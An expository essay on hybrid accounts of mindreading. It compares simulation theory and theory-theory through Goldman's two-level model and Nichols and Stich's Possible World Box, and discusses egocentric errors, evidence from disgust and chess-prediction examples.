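# Hybrid accounts of mindreading and the theory needed to correct for differences between minds

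## What are simulation and theory, and why does it matter which of them we use to read minds?

Mindreading is attributing mental states to others and using those states to predict or explain what they do. Psychologists often call this ability mentalising or theory of mind. Philosophers tend to speak of folk psychology, meaning the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and the like, together with whatever knowledge lies behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives an everyday example. Steve wants a banana, and he believes that there are none left at home but that the local grocery still has some. Anyone who knows this can explain why he has just gone out, predict where he is heading, and arrange to run into him there.

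Two accounts of how people read minds have competed since the 1980s. Theory-theorists hold that the mindreader applies information about how minds work. Simulation theorists hold that she uses her own mind as a model of the other person's. Many researchers now accept a hybrid account, in which mindreading uses both theory and simulation, each with a specified role. The psychological dispute between these accounts also bears on whether beliefs and desires exist, because the best-known argument against their existence assumes that everyday mindreading relies on a theory.

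### Mindreading by theory

Theory-theory is the view that mindreading applies a body of information, mostly unconscious, about how minds work. A standard sample of that information is the law of the practical syllogism:

> If a person desires an outcome, and believes that a certain action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, she will decide to perform that action.

Steve wants a banana and believes that going to the grocery will get him one. Other things being equal, he will decide to go. A mindreader who reasons this way needs a law linking desires and beliefs to decisions, and two facts about Steve. She does not need to resemble him, and could reach the same conclusion even if she had never wanted anything. A full theory would include many more laws, such as one linking what is in front of a person's open eyes to what that person sees.

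Few people would recognise themselves in this description, or be able to state the theory they are supposed to use. *What is folk psychology?* (Stich and Ravenscroft, 1994) traces the idea to two sources that make it less strange. The first is a story from 1956 by the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. He imagined ancestors who could talk only about public objects, until a genius named Jones explained their intelligent behaviour by positing inner episodes modelled on speech. Jones's companions learned to apply his theory to one another, and then to report their own "thoughts" without first watching what they did. Sellars used the story to show that people could talk about their minds just as we do, with the same air of direct access, and still be using a theory that might be wrong. The second source is cognitive science, where researchers commonly explain an ability by positing rules that people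 follow without being able to state them. Speakers judge at once whether a sentence is grammatical, yet most would need a course in linguistics to understand the rules that, on this approach, guide their judgement. Theory-theorists think of folk psychology in the same way, but they disagree about its origin. Some think that children construct it by testing hypotheses, as scientists do, and others that much of it is innate.

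Stich and Nichols (1995), in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, count any internally represented body of information about psychological processes as a theory, even if it consists of rules of thumb and resembles a cook's knowledge more than a physicist's. Other writers reserve the word for information that includes laws and theoretical entities. Stich and Nichols regard the choice as terminological, and for their purposes it is. The choice matters more when we ask whether the "theory" in mindreading could be false, because a loose collection of rules of thumb about people can be wrong in many small ways without being wrong as a whole.

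### Mindreading by simulation

Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, explained the rival view with an analogy to aeroplanes. An engineer wants to know how a newly built plane will behave at a certain speed. She can calculate the answer from the plane's specifications and a textbook of aerodynamics, or she can build a model, put it in a wind tunnel and watch. With the second method she gets her answer mainly from the model, but Stich and Nichols point out that she also needs a little theory, since she must have some idea which properties of the plane her model has to share.

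Simulation theory is the view that we read others' minds mainly by reusing our own mental processes as a model of theirs. We usually do this in our heads, whereas an engineer can test a physical model of a plane in a wind tunnel. If she only imagined the test, she would have no model to observe and would have to rely on her stored knowledge of planes, so there would be no clear difference between using a model and using a theory. That difference remains when we imagine another person, because we can use our own mind as the model.

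In Stich and Nichols's simplified picture, a person's decision-making system takes her beliefs and desires as input and produces a decision, which passes to the mechanisms that control action. To simulate someone else, the target, she disconnects the system from those mechanisms and gives it pretend inputs, which are beliefs and desires she adopts in imagination because she thinks the target has them. The system runs as usual, and she treats its decision as a prediction of what the target will do. This is off-line use, which means running one's own reasoning or decision process on pretend inputs without acting on the result. The philosopher Robert Gordon, whose 1986 paper *Folk Psychology as Simulation* helped launch modern simulation theory, wrote in a passage Stich and Nichols quote that the decision "isn't actually executed but rather ends up as an anticipation" of the other's behaviour.

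To predict what Steve will do, the simulator imagines wanting a banana, imagines believing that the grocery has some and the kitchen has none, and finds herself deciding to go to the grocery. She never consults the law of the practical syllogism. Her decisions may conform to that law, but they can do so even if she hasn't stored it, much as a model wing generates lift without containing a theory of aerodynamics.

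We can use the same procedure to explain behaviour by running it as a series of trials. Suppose a stranger in a restaurant addresses us in a foreign language. We can try out pairs of beliefs and desires until one yields the decision to speak that way. He may speak no other language and want to ask something, or he may hope to impress us or make us laugh. Several pairs will pass this test, so we need something else to choose among them. If we know that he is a dour man who never jokes, we can drop the attempt at humour, but that knowledge did not come from the simulation.

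The philosopher Daniel Dennett suspected that all simulation was really theorising. Someone who pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind can imagine only as much as she knows of engineering, so why should pretending to be another person be any different? In *Interpretation Psychologized*, Alvin Goldman (1989) replied that a simulation can succeed in two ways. Simulating a bridge has to be theory-driven, but simulating a person can be process-driven. The simulator can then reach the right result without knowing how the process works, so long as she starts from states relevantly like the target's and the same kind of process operates in both of them. This is a good reply, but it means that a simulation can run perfectly and still give the wrong answer, because the pretend inputs were wrong or because the target's mind works differently.

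Goldman's evidence for simulation included a study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the study's scenario, two travellers reach the airport thirty minutes after their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane learns that his flight left on time, and Mr Tees that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. When asked who was more upset, 96 per cent of participants chose Mr Tees. Goldman thought it absurd to suppose that they had all used a tacit theory to answer; he thought they had simply imagined being each man. This counts against a theory made of laws, but less against theory-theory in the broad sense, because Stich and Nichols would count a rule of thumb like "a near miss hurts more than a wide one" as part of a theory.

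Simulation theorists also appeal to efficiency. In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, Gordon (2025) asks why a system should build a general theory of systems like itself when it could use itself as a stand-in for them. This argument has some force, but it shows at most what an efficient brain would do. As Davies (1994) observed, simulation theorists "are united by what they oppose", and their opposition to theory-theory soon drew them into a larger dispute.

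### The argument that there are no beliefs

Eliminativism is the view that beliefs and desires do not exist because the folk theory that posits them is radically false. Its best-known statement is Churchland (1981), *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*. Eliminativists expect us to conclude that beliefs do not exist, as we did with demons, a comparison that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* explains. People once attributed bizarre behaviour to malevolent spirits, but modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome contain nothing that we could sensibly identify with a spirit, so we concluded that there had never been any. We do not always deny that something exists when our theory of it fails. When physicists came to understand electromagnetic radiation, they revised much of what people had thought about light, but they identified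 light with a form of that radiation and did not deny that it existed.

Stich and Ravenscroft find four claims in the eliminativist literature:

1. "Belief", "desire" and similar words are theoretical terms of a common-sense theory of the mind, which many call folk psychology.
2. That theory is seriously mistaken. Much of what it implies about the causes of behaviour is false.
3. A mature science of the mind and brain will make no use of beliefs and desires.
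4. Beliefs and desires do not exist.

The charge that folk psychology is mistaken clearly presupposes that it is a theory, but Stich and Ravenscroft say the connections between the later claims are unclear. Some writers seem to infer directly from the theory's falsity that beliefs don't exist. It then follows almost immediately that a mature science won't invoke beliefs, since it shouldn't invoke what doesn't exist. Others seem to argue that because folk psychology is false, a mature science will do without its posits, and that those posits therefore don't exist. Explicit arguments for that last step are hard to find.

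Eliminativists and their opponents mostly argued over whether folk psychology is false, with eliminativists pointing to the dismal record of other folk theories. Simulation theorists could instead deny that it is a theory. If people predict Steve's behaviour by running their own decision process off-line, they are not applying a theory to him, so there is no theory to be false. Gordon made the point in 1986. Goldman credited him with it and wrote that if there is no folk theory, in the sense of a set of common-sense generalisations that define the mental terms, then eliminativists have lost an important premise. Stich and Nichols wrote that Gordon and Goldman, if right, would have "pulled the rug out from under the eliminativists". They enjoyed the irony that simulation theorists answer eliminativists, who deny that beliefs exist on the grounds that folk psychology is radically false, by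 denying that folk psychology, the supposed tacit theory, exists.

Stich and Nichols were describing what would follow from simulation theory, which they rejected as very implausible on the evidence of the time. Within two years, Stich also gave up the claim that this would follow, because he had come to think that eliminativists could look for their target outside the mindreader's head. Even if the escape works, it only removes one reason for thinking that there are no beliefs, and only to the extent that mindreaders really do manage without a theory.

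### Why many accounts became hybrids

Simulators do need some theory, and Goldman never claimed otherwise. The difficulty already appears in his 1989 paper. A chess novice who wants to anticipate a master's next move must imagine having the master's skill as well as the master's goals and position on the board, and people often lack the information to make that adjustment accurately. Churchland pressed the point with harder cases, noting that people blind from birth understand the sighted, and that people who have never felt profound grief can make sense of those who have. Goldman answered that these were extreme examples of something he had already granted, that simulators need ordinary empirical information to allow for individual differences. He added that some predictions may involve no simulation at the time: if Jones always greets people with a smile and Brown with a grunt, their acquaintances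 will simply expect them to do so.

Jane Heal, who with Gordon founded modern simulation theory in 1986, later drew a principled boundary between what simulation can handle and what requires theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she limits simulation to rational transitions between states that have content, as when someone who wants sushi and believes that a certain restaurant will deliver it decides to call. To predict what state of mind a drug will produce in someone, we have to know what the drug does, because imagining having swallowed it doesn't help.

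Critics of simulation also made concessions. The psychologist Paul Harris had asked how an English speaker predicts which sentences other speakers will judge ungrammatical. Surely she notes how each sentence strikes her and assumes that it will strike others the same way. It would be extravagant to suppose that she also has a separate theory of other people's grammar. Stich and Nichols agreed in 1995, and were willing to call the process a kind of simulation. They were also intrigued by the idea that people predict what others will infer by reasoning from the others' premises themselves. If Sven believes that all Italians like pasta and learns that Maria is Italian, we may predict his conclusion by drawing it ourselves in pretence and attributing it to him. But they did not concede that people predict actions by taking their own decision system off-line.

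Once each side granted that mindreading also involves the other's method, the debate turned to how much each method contributes. Theory-led hybrids, such as the one Nichols and Stich defended in 2003, hold that we read minds mainly by using tacit information about them, with simulation as a supplement. Simulation-led hybrids, such as Heal's and the one Goldman published in 2006, give simulation the main role and theory a smaller but necessary one.

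In Gordon's recent work, the mindreader by default treats the world as the same for herself and the target, except where something shows a difference. He compares this to video compression, in which each frame begins as a copy of the last and the system records only the changes. The default often works for people who share a situation, but it also fails in ordinary cases. Suppose that an acquaintance will soon vote, and that candidate A seems the obvious choice to the mindreader. If she runs her own decision process unaltered, she will predict that he will vote for A. This may be an egocentric error, in which she attributes to the target a state that she has and he lacks. To avoid it, she must quarantine her own preferences, that is, keep them out of the simulation, and put others in their place. She may recall things he has said, or how he dresses and what he eats, and come to simulate a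 man who would vote for B.

Such a change is a correction, and it relies on a difference assumption, a claim about how the target differs from the simulator. She might assume that he cares more about taxes than she does, or that he distrusts anyone who has held office. Her decision system did not supply this information about his mind, and it may be false. Simulation was supposed to protect belief and desire from refutation by leaving no theory to refute. What happens to that protection once mindreaders need theory again to correct for differences between other minds and their own?

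## How does Goldman combine two kinds of simulation with theory?

Alvin Goldman's 2006 book *Simulating Minds* gives the most detailed account by a simulation theorist of how much theory simulators need to correct for differences between minds, and at what point they need it. Goldman divides simulation into two kinds. Low-level simulation happens automatically when we see another person's face or movements. High-level simulation takes place in imagination and draws much more on information about the other person.

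Goldman gives one definition for both kinds of simulation. According to Spaulding's *Simulation Theory*, Goldman counts one process as a simulation of another if it resembles the other in some significant respect and, in doing so, fulfils one of its own functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why he needs the second condition. If Lisa sees a banana while her friend visualizes one, their experiences resemble each other, but only the friend is simulating, because visualizing has the function of resembling sight and sight has no corresponding function.

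### Low-level simulation and the evidence from disgust

Neuroscientists discovered the likely mechanism of low-level simulation by accident. Around 1990, Giacomo Rizzolatti's team in Parma was recording from single neurons in a macaque's premotor cortex, which helps control action. Some of the neurons that fired when the monkey grasped an object also fired when it sat still and watched an experimenter grasp one while setting up the next trial. Researchers named these mirror neurons, and later studies reported similar mechanisms in humans for action, touch, pain and disgust. Goldman calls it "mirroring" when the sight of someone else's action or feeling activates such a mechanism.

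Goldman thinks that emotions and sensations provide the best evidence that mirroring contributes to mindreading. Disgust is especially convenient to study because, as the review *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* notes, experimenters can trigger it repeatedly with nasty tastes and smells. In 2003, Bruno Wicker and colleagues scanned participants' brains while they watched video clips of disgusted faces and then while they inhaled odorants that strongly disgusted them. The left anterior insula, part of a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, responded preferentially to both the faces and the smells.

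Goldman concluded that seeing a disgusted face produces mirrored disgust in the observer, usually fainter than ordinary disgust. He also holds that this mirrored feeling helps cause the judgement that the other person is disgusted. The scans support the first claim much better than the second. Barlassina (2012) points out in *Simulation is not enough* that nobody asked the participants what the people in the clips were feeling, and that even if someone had, the scans would have shown only that the mirrored feeling and the judgement occur together.

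There is some doubt about the first claim too, because activity in the insula isn't a sure sign of disgust. A 2025 paper, *The development and initial findings of a DISGUST scale*, cites evidence that anger also activates the left insula. Felt disgust also seems to involve much more of the brain than the insula. In a 2026 study of 142 people, *Disgust Propensity, Not Disgust Sensitivity, Shapes the Reactivity of a Subjective Disgust Circuit in Humans*, a person's general proneness to disgust affected how the insula, striatum, thalamus and hippocampus responded to disgusting images.

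Goldman cited two patients with extensive damage to the insula, NK and B, as evidence that feeling disgust helps to cause the judgement that someone else feels it. If observers recognise disgust in a face by mirroring it, someone who can no longer feel disgust should have trouble recognising it. Researchers had described both patients as impaired in feeling disgust, and both had selective difficulty recognising it from faces.

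Barlassina accepts Goldman's conclusion but finds this evidence weak. The researchers who studied B inferred his loss of disgust from everyday dealings with him, without any experimental test. Those who studied NK tested him, but with a verbal questionnaire, which probably measured what he knew about disgust better than what he felt.

Barlassina finds stronger evidence in Huntington's disease, an inherited condition that gradually damages the brain. In a 2005 study, people with the disease failed to respond normally to vomit-like smells and to disgusting tastes such as ketchup mixed with yogurt. Their general sense of smell and their ratings of pleasant tastes and smells matched those of the comparison group, so a general loss of taste or smell doesn't explain the result. Other studies found that people with Huntington's disease are very poor at recognising disgusted faces, and that carriers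 of the gene can have the same difficulty before other symptoms appear. Among such carriers, those who had lost more tissue in the anterior insula had more trouble recognising disgust.

These paired deficits answer part of a challenge from the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe. On Goldman's account, mindreaders must reuse one of their own mechanisms and base their attribution of a mental state on its output. In *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think it is*, Saxe (2009) accepts that observers often come to match the states of the people they watch, but finds no evidence that they base their attributions on the match. The findings on Huntington's disease make a connection between feeling and recognition more likely, but they don't show that recognition depends on the feeling, because the insula might contribute separately to both.

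Goldman may be right about faces, but people also recognise disgust from other cues, such as posture. Barlassina argues from further findings on Huntington's disease that simulation cannot explain this ability, which depends on theoretical knowledge of disgust. He reasons that if people who have lost the feeling of disgust can still recognise it from posture, they are not doing so by mirroring the feeling.

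A simulation theorist might reply that we read postures by imagining what would make us stand like that. But imagined disgust seems to depend on the same part of the brain as mirrored disgust. Jabbi, Bastiaansen and Keysers (2008), in *A Common Anterior Insula Representation of Disgust Observation, Experience and Imagination*, scanned the same people while they watched actors taste something and look disgusted, while they tasted bitter liquids themselves, and while they read and imagined disgusting scenes. The anterior insula and the cortex next to it were active in all three conditions, so damage there would probably weaken both imagined and mirrored disgust. Goldman does better to accept the point. He can do so without giving up his account, because Barlassina's is meant to supplement it and Goldman never claimed that all mindreading is simulation.

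### High-level simulation and the weaker chess player

De Vignemont (2009), in *Drawing the boundary between low-level and high-level mindreading*, quotes Goldman as requiring high-level mindreading to have at least one of three features: it concerns relatively complex states such as beliefs and desires, the mindreader has some voluntary control over it, or she is to some degree conscious of it. Typical cases, such as choosing a move at chess, have all three.

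Suppose that Mira, a strong club chess player, is playing Leo, who learned the game last year. She has left a pawn undefended as bait. If Leo takes it with his queen, she can trap the queen three moves later. On Goldman's model, Mira predicts whether Leo will take the pawn by simulating his decision, then introspecting the result, and then attributing it to him.

In the simulation stage, she imagines being in Leo's position. She takes his desire to win and his beliefs about the board as pretend inputs and runs her own decision-making process on them off-line. She decides, in pretence, to take the pawn.

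Mira already needs information about Leo to choose these inputs. Some of it is easy to get because they are both looking at the same board, so she can assume that he sees where the pieces are. But she can't tell from the board what he wants. He may be playing for a draw, or he may want a quick finish because he has a train to catch.

Mira can look for clues in Leo's last move, which brought his queen within reach of the pawn. Spaulding calls this retrodictive simulation. Leo may have wanted the pawn, or he may have been defending his king. As with the stranger in the restaurant, Mira can't tell by simulation alone which explanation is right, or when to stop looking for others. Critics call this the threat of collapse, because simulation theory seems to need the same knowledge that theory-theorists posit. Spaulding lists Goldman among the simulation theorists who have responded by adopting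 a hybrid account.

Mira must also quarantine knowledge that Leo lacks. If she lets her knowledge of the trap into the simulation, she will decide to leave the pawn alone and predict that Leo will too. Goldman treats such failures as egocentric biases, and experiments have found them even in people who knew that others had less information. But Mira can't decide what to quarantine without some idea of what Leo will miss. If she quarantines not only the trap but also the common advice to be suspicious of free pawns, which his teacher may well have given him, she may underestimate him.

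Leo's weakness raises a further difficulty, because Mira will simulate him with the same ability to calculate that she used to find the trap. Even if she sets aside her belief that the trap is there, she may find it again. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the simulator as solving the other person's problem herself, "with adjustments for evident disparities, e.g., in skill level". To adjust for Leo's skill, Mira has to stop calculating at roughly the point where he would, and she needs information about him to know where that is.

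In the introspection stage, Mira attends to what the simulation has produced and classifies it as a decision to take the pawn. She needs no information about Leo for this, because the state is her own, but she does need the concept of a decision. If she could recognise a decision only by applying a theory that defines what decisions are, every simulation would include some folk theory. Goldman therefore has good reason to say that she recognises the decision by introspection.

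Robert Gordon thinks that mindreaders can usually do without this stage. In his view, once Mira has re-centred her imagination on Leo, so that "I" refers to him, she is already representing his state of mind and does not need to apply a concept to it. Goldman and others object that mindreading means judging that someone is in a certain state, which requires a concept of that state. Someone might feel mirrored disgust without judging that anyone else is disgusted. The objection is persuasive if mindreading has to end in a judgement, but Gordon denies that it does.

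Finally, in the attribution stage, Mira judges that Leo will decide to take the pawn. For Goldman, this judgement is the act of mindreading, and the earlier stages are its causes. The judgement presupposes that Leo's beliefs and desires lead him to decisions in much the way Mira's do. She can still correct the result at this stage. If she knows that Leo gets nervous about moving his queen, she may lower her confidence or change the prediction.

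Before any of this, Mira had to decide whether to simulate Leo at all. If he has taken every free pawn in their last ten games, she can simply infer that he will take this one. But such rules have exceptions. Leo probably won't take the pawn if he sees that Mira is about to checkmate him. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that we notice exceptions by putting ourselves in the other person's situation, and so may use simulation to check whether a rule applies. That is plausible for unfamiliar situations, but in familiar ones Mira may just know another rule, that even beginners respond to a threat of mate when they notice it.

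### What Goldman concedes and what he keeps

Goldman kept the concessions he had made to theory in 1989. In *Simulating Minds* he claims only that mindreading is often simulation-based, and says it is still unreasonable to demand a precise answer about how often.

The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that this leaves Goldman's claim empty, and favors a test that Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft suggested, which judges how important simulation is by how badly people would read minds without it. This is a better test, though simulation theorists have never said how badly people would have to do for simulation to count as important. Without simulation, Mira could manage quite well against Leo with a few rules about beginners, but she would probably do worse in an unusual position that none of her rules covered.

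Goldman still uses simulation to explain the step from inputs to decision. Mira needs to know what Leo wants and what he has noticed, but she doesn't need a law about how people combine desires and beliefs, because her own decision process combines them. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that Goldman's definition of simulation doesn't guarantee even this independence from theory. A super-reasoner who knew enough about vision could use theory alone to work out a mental image resembling what Lisa sees, and that image would satisfy the definition. Hurley proposed that simulation essentially involves reusing a mechanism, such as the one for sight.

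Goldman replied that reuse is not enough. If someone pictures the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa looks at a banana, he is reusing his visual mechanism, but he isn't simulating her experience. In later work Goldman seems to favour a definition that requires both resemblance and reuse. This is the right amendment for a hybrid account, because Mira can use theory to choose her inputs and still count as simulating, as long as her own decision process produces the move from those inputs.

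The choice of a weaker opponent matters because Spaulding defines simulation more strictly. She requires that the process run off-line, on stand-ins for the target's states, and that its success depend on closely replicating what happens in the target. Without these requirements, too much would count as simulation. For example, a baseball fan who sees that a runner is too far from first base may expect the pitcher to throw there. She and the pitcher notice the same thing and reason alike, but she has only used her eyes and judgement in the normal way to work out what the pitcher ought to do.

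The same could be true of Mira if Leo were her equal. She could look for Black's best move and predict that he would play it, which would be ordinary chess analysis. Against the real Leo, she has to reason from a view of the board that she doesn't hold. This makes it much clearer that she is simulating him, but it is also where she most needs information about how he differs from her. The cases that best show simulation to be a distinct method are therefore poor evidence that it can work without theory.

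### Are pretend desires real desires?

Mira wants to beat Leo, but to simulate him she has to want Black to win, at least in pretence. Tooming (2015), in *Without pretense*, doubts that pretend desires differ in kind from real ones. He also thinks it's unclear whether we need pretend beliefs to explain the experiments on simulating beliefs and desires. Goldman can't drop these states because high-level simulation depends on them, so Tooming concludes that the high-level model may be incoherent.

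The worry is more serious for desires than for beliefs. Mira's pretend belief that the pawn is safe is easy to tell apart from her real belief that it is bait, because the two contradict each other. Conflict with a real desire doesn't show that a desire is pretend, because people often want incompatible things. So Mira's desire for Black to win could be a real one that lasts a few seconds.

The best reply is that the two states have different effects. Mira's pretend desire leads only to a pretend decision, and gives her no inclination to play badly and help Leo. A real desire for Black to win would compete with her desire to beat him, even if it were the weaker of the two.

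This reply works only if Mira's pretend desire stays quarantined from her own decisions. If it influenced her own moves, it would be hard to say what still made it pretend. Tooming allows that Goldman's theory could survive, because it includes another model of mindreading, but simulation has a much smaller role in that model. A hybrid theorist who relied on it would be retreating towards theory-theory, but the hybrid account would not be refuted.

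### Is there a boundary between the two levels?

De Vignemont thinks that Goldman has described the ends of a continuum rather than two kinds of mindreading, and argues that none of his criteria separates them. Consciousness doesn't distinguish them, because some people consciously feel a touch on their own skin when they see someone touch another person, while Goldman himself says that much high-level mindreading is unconscious. The brain areas involved don't distinguish them either, because imagining a movement, which Goldman classes as high-level, uses much of the same circuitry as watching someone else move. The two levels can even concern the same states, since we can share a friend's sadness by seeing her face or by imagining her loss.

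Her most interesting evidence suggests that mirroring is not fully automatic, because what we know or feel about a person can affect it. In one study, participants played a money game with people who treated them fairly or unfairly, and later saw those people in pain. When an unfair player was in pain, women still showed activity in the brain's pain network, but men did not. Another study found no such activity in medical practitioners watching painful procedures. In a third, participants responded less to pain that they knew was part of a useful treatment.

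Goldman could answer that mirroring starts automatically and that knowledge suppresses it afterwards. De Vignemont replies that knowledge may instead help determine whether mirroring starts at all, and that the studies available in 2009 couldn't distinguish between these two possibilities. If she is right, low-level simulation may already involve some theory.

In his reply that year, in the symposium where her paper appeared, Goldman instead distinguishes high-level simulation by the psychological mechanism that produces it, imagination. When we picture a scene, imagination draws on parts of the visual system but "takes the lead" in directing them. This position is stronger than the list of features because it allows for a few conscious cases of mirroring and a few unconscious cases of imagining. It also fits a remark in *Simulating Minds*, which Spaulding quotes, that imagination can be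 covert and automatic.

The evidence for a single controlling mechanism is suggestive. Goldman points out that one brain network is active when people remember their past, picture their future, take another person's perspective and imagine navigating a place. Jabbi and colleagues found that observing, feeling and imagining disgust all involve the anterior insula, but that its functional connections with other regions differ in each case. This is roughly what we should expect if different processes use a shared mechanism. It doesn't show that mirroring occurs without imagination, and some neuroscientists interpret mirror activity as the observer imagining making the movement herself. If they are right, the two levels of simulation overlap for action, whether or not they do for disgust.

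Spaulding would apply her stricter definition to both levels. She accepts that imagination can work unconsciously and involuntarily, so she can say that mirroring too runs off-line on stand-ins for the target's states. On her view, a continuum between the levels would not be a problem for simulation theory, because the same process would operate at every point on it. Goldman resists this because he ties off-line use and pretend states to the high level.

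The difference in control still matters for correcting errors. Mira can try to keep her knowledge of the trap out of her simulation, but people can't choose what to keep out of mirroring. De Vignemont grants that this is partly true and argues that mirroring has its own egocentric errors. People with alexithymia, who have little awareness of their own emotions, showed no activity in the pain network when they saw someone hurt, so they may fail to notice the other person's pain. Someone with chronic back pain might make the opposite mistake and see pain in a person who is comfortably lifting a heavy box.

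People can correct such errors. The medical practitioners showed no mirrored pain, but they still believed that their patients were hurting, and the scans showed activity in areas that Goldman associates with high-level mindreading. De Vignemont takes this as a case of high-level mindreading overruling low-level mindreading. The practitioners could disregard the missing response, without changing how they mirrored pain, because they knew something else about their patients, for example that a needle hurts.

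## How do Nichols and Stich divide the work between simulation and information?

Goldman began with simulation and added theory where simulators needed it. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich came to their hybrid account from theory-theory, which they defended for much of the 1990s. In *Reading One's Own Mind* (2004), they recall then deciding that the debate was no longer useful.

One reason was that simulation theorists used the word "simulation" for very different things. In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Stich and Nichols (1997) pointed out that if Nichols wants to know how a drug will affect Stich, he can take some himself. He would be using his own mind as a model of Stich's, and nobody doubts that people can do this. But he wouldn't be pretending anything, so the example is no evidence that people can run their decision-making system on pretend beliefs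 and desires. Stich and Nichols concluded that we should ask of each mental mechanism whether people reuse it to read other minds, instead of asking whether simulation theory is true.

In *Mindreading*, Nichols and Stich (2003) proposed a detailed model in which some parts simulate the target's mental processes, some rely on rich bodies of information, and some do neither.

### A workspace borrowed from pretence

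Nichols and Stich first developed the central part of their model to explain games of pretence. In an experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie, two-year-olds pretended to fill two toy cups with juice or tea. The experimenter turned one cup upside down, shook it and put it back beside the other. When he asked which cup was empty, the children pointed to the one he had turned over, although both were empty. They had worked this out from the premise that both cups had been filled, which they did not believe.

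In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, Nichols and Stich explain pretense by positing a Possible World Box, a mental workspace that holds a description of how things would be if some supposition were true. They draw it beside a Belief Box and a Desire Box. The boxes represent the roles thoughts play, not places in the brain. Saying that a thought is in the Belief Box means that it has the causes and effects typical of a belief. Thoughts in the Possible World Box have different causes and effects, so a child who pretends that a banana is a telephone does not end up believing that bananas are sometimes telephones.

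Nichols and Stich suppose that the workspace holds everything the pretending child believes, as well as the supposition. She needs those beliefs to work out what follows from the supposition. "This cup is full" implies nothing about what happens when someone tips the cup over, unless we add what she knows about cups and liquids. Some of her beliefs will contradict the supposition, so she needs a way to remove them from the workspace.

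People also need such a mechanism outside pretence, because a new belief often requires them to give up old ones. For example, Nichols thinks that his baby is asleep with her teddy bear beside her. Then he hears the bear hit the floor, followed by giggling, and has to revise several beliefs at once. Nichols and Stich call this mechanism the UpDater. They admit that nobody knows how it works, though it clearly does, and they propose that it treats a supposition in the Possible World Box as it would treat a new belief. The inference mechanism that produces our ordinary beliefs then draws conclusions from whatever is left.

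Pretenders also add things that nothing in the game implies. When Nichols and Stich had students act out dinner in a fancy restaurant, one waiter pretended to bring a two-handed sword to cut the lamb chops and accidentally behead a diner. A mindreader has less freedom, because her description has to match what the target believes, and the mechanisms of pretence don't supply that information. Their 2003 model therefore adds mechanisms for detecting what other people perceive, want and believe. It also includes a planner, which works out how to reach a goal, and a coordinator, which calls on the other parts as needed.

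### Where will Owen go for ice cream?

Suppose Owen rings his friend Ruth and says he is going out to buy ice cream. He usually gets it at the corner shop. Ruth knows that the shop closed down on Tuesday, but Owen has been abroad all week and got home an hour ago. We can follow her prediction through the model one part at a time.

Ruth first needs to know what Owen wants. Her desire-detection mechanism infers this from what he has said, using stored information about how people's words and actions reveal their desires. It could also have used his expression or past behaviour. Whether Ruth herself likes ice cream makes no difference at this step.

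The coordinator then uses the Possible World Box to build a description of the world as Owen sees it, starting with Ruth's own beliefs. Ruth assumes Owen believes that ice cream melts and that shops expect payment because she believes these things herself, though they have never discussed them. At this stage she is reusing the contents of her own mind but not yet running any of its processes.

The first draft also includes Ruth's belief that the shop has closed. If it stayed there, she would make the egocentric error of predicting that Owen will go somewhere else. Her perception-detection mechanism prevents this by working out what he has and hasn't seen. The notice on the shop door went up on Tuesday, when he was abroad, so he can't have read it. Another mechanism uses this result to detect a belief that differs from hers. People who have neither seen nor heard of a change usually go on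 believing what they believed before, so Ruth concludes that Owen still believes the shop is open. This conclusion is her difference assumption. Both mechanisms use stored information, the first about how seeing depends on where people are, and the second about how beliefs depend on evidence.

That belief goes into the workspace, where it does the same job as "this cup is full" in the children's game. Ruth also believes that the shop's freezer is empty and that the supermarket is now the nearest place to buy ice cream, and the UpDater removes both beliefs from the workspace. She is reusing her own mind at this step, since she would drop the same beliefs if she heard that the shop had reopened.

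For that reason, the UpDater won't remove everything Owen doesn't know. Suppose an ice-cream van began stopping outside his house on Wednesday. Ruth's belief about the van is consistent with the shop being open, so it stays in the workspace. Unless she separately detects that Owen hasn't heard about the van, she will predict that he will buy his ice cream from it.

If she does detect it, her inference mechanism concludes from the remaining beliefs that ice cream is available at the corner shop. This is simulation too, because she uses the same mechanism to form her own beliefs. The conclusion stays quarantined in the workspace, and Ruth comes to believe only that Owen believes it.

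Her planner then works out that, in the world she has described, he can get ice cream by walking to the corner shop. Ruth would use the same planner for her own errands, so this step also reuses her mind. But she doesn't have to want ice cream, even in pretence, because people can make plans for goals they don't have. Stich and Nichols had similarly argued in 1995 that a driver might work out the best route to a restaurant without pretending to want to go there, much as an engineer works out how to build a bridge. The model therefore avoids Tooming's worry that pretend desires may not differ in kind from real ones.

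Finally, the coordinator turns the plan into a prediction that Owen will walk to the corner shop. This step depends on the assumption that he will do what he thinks will get him what he wants, which is very close to the law of the practical syllogism. The assumption may be built into how the coordinator works rather than stored by Ruth as information. Even so, it brings the model closer to theory-theory at the step from the target's beliefs and desires to a decision, which Goldman explains by simulation.

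### The default and its exceptions

Assuming by default that other people share one's beliefs saves the mindreader an enormous amount of work, and Stich and Nichols thought that even a thoroughgoing theory-theorist would need this default. In their 1997 example, Nichols has to predict whom Stich would expect to become president if Bill Clinton died. The answer depends on whether Stich believes that the vice-president takes over and that Al Gore is the vice-president. They have never discussed this, so Nichols assumes that Stich believes what he does. Stich and Nichols knew of almost no other serious proposal about how to apply a theory of reasoning to a person whose beliefs are mostly unknown.

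The default is hard to classify as either simulation or theory, because Nichols isn't running a process on pretend inputs or applying a law about minds. In 1997 Stich and Nichols were willing to call it a kind of simulation, in a sense so broad that they thought the word had become useless. It seems a good candidate for one of the processes that they put in neither category in their 2003 book.

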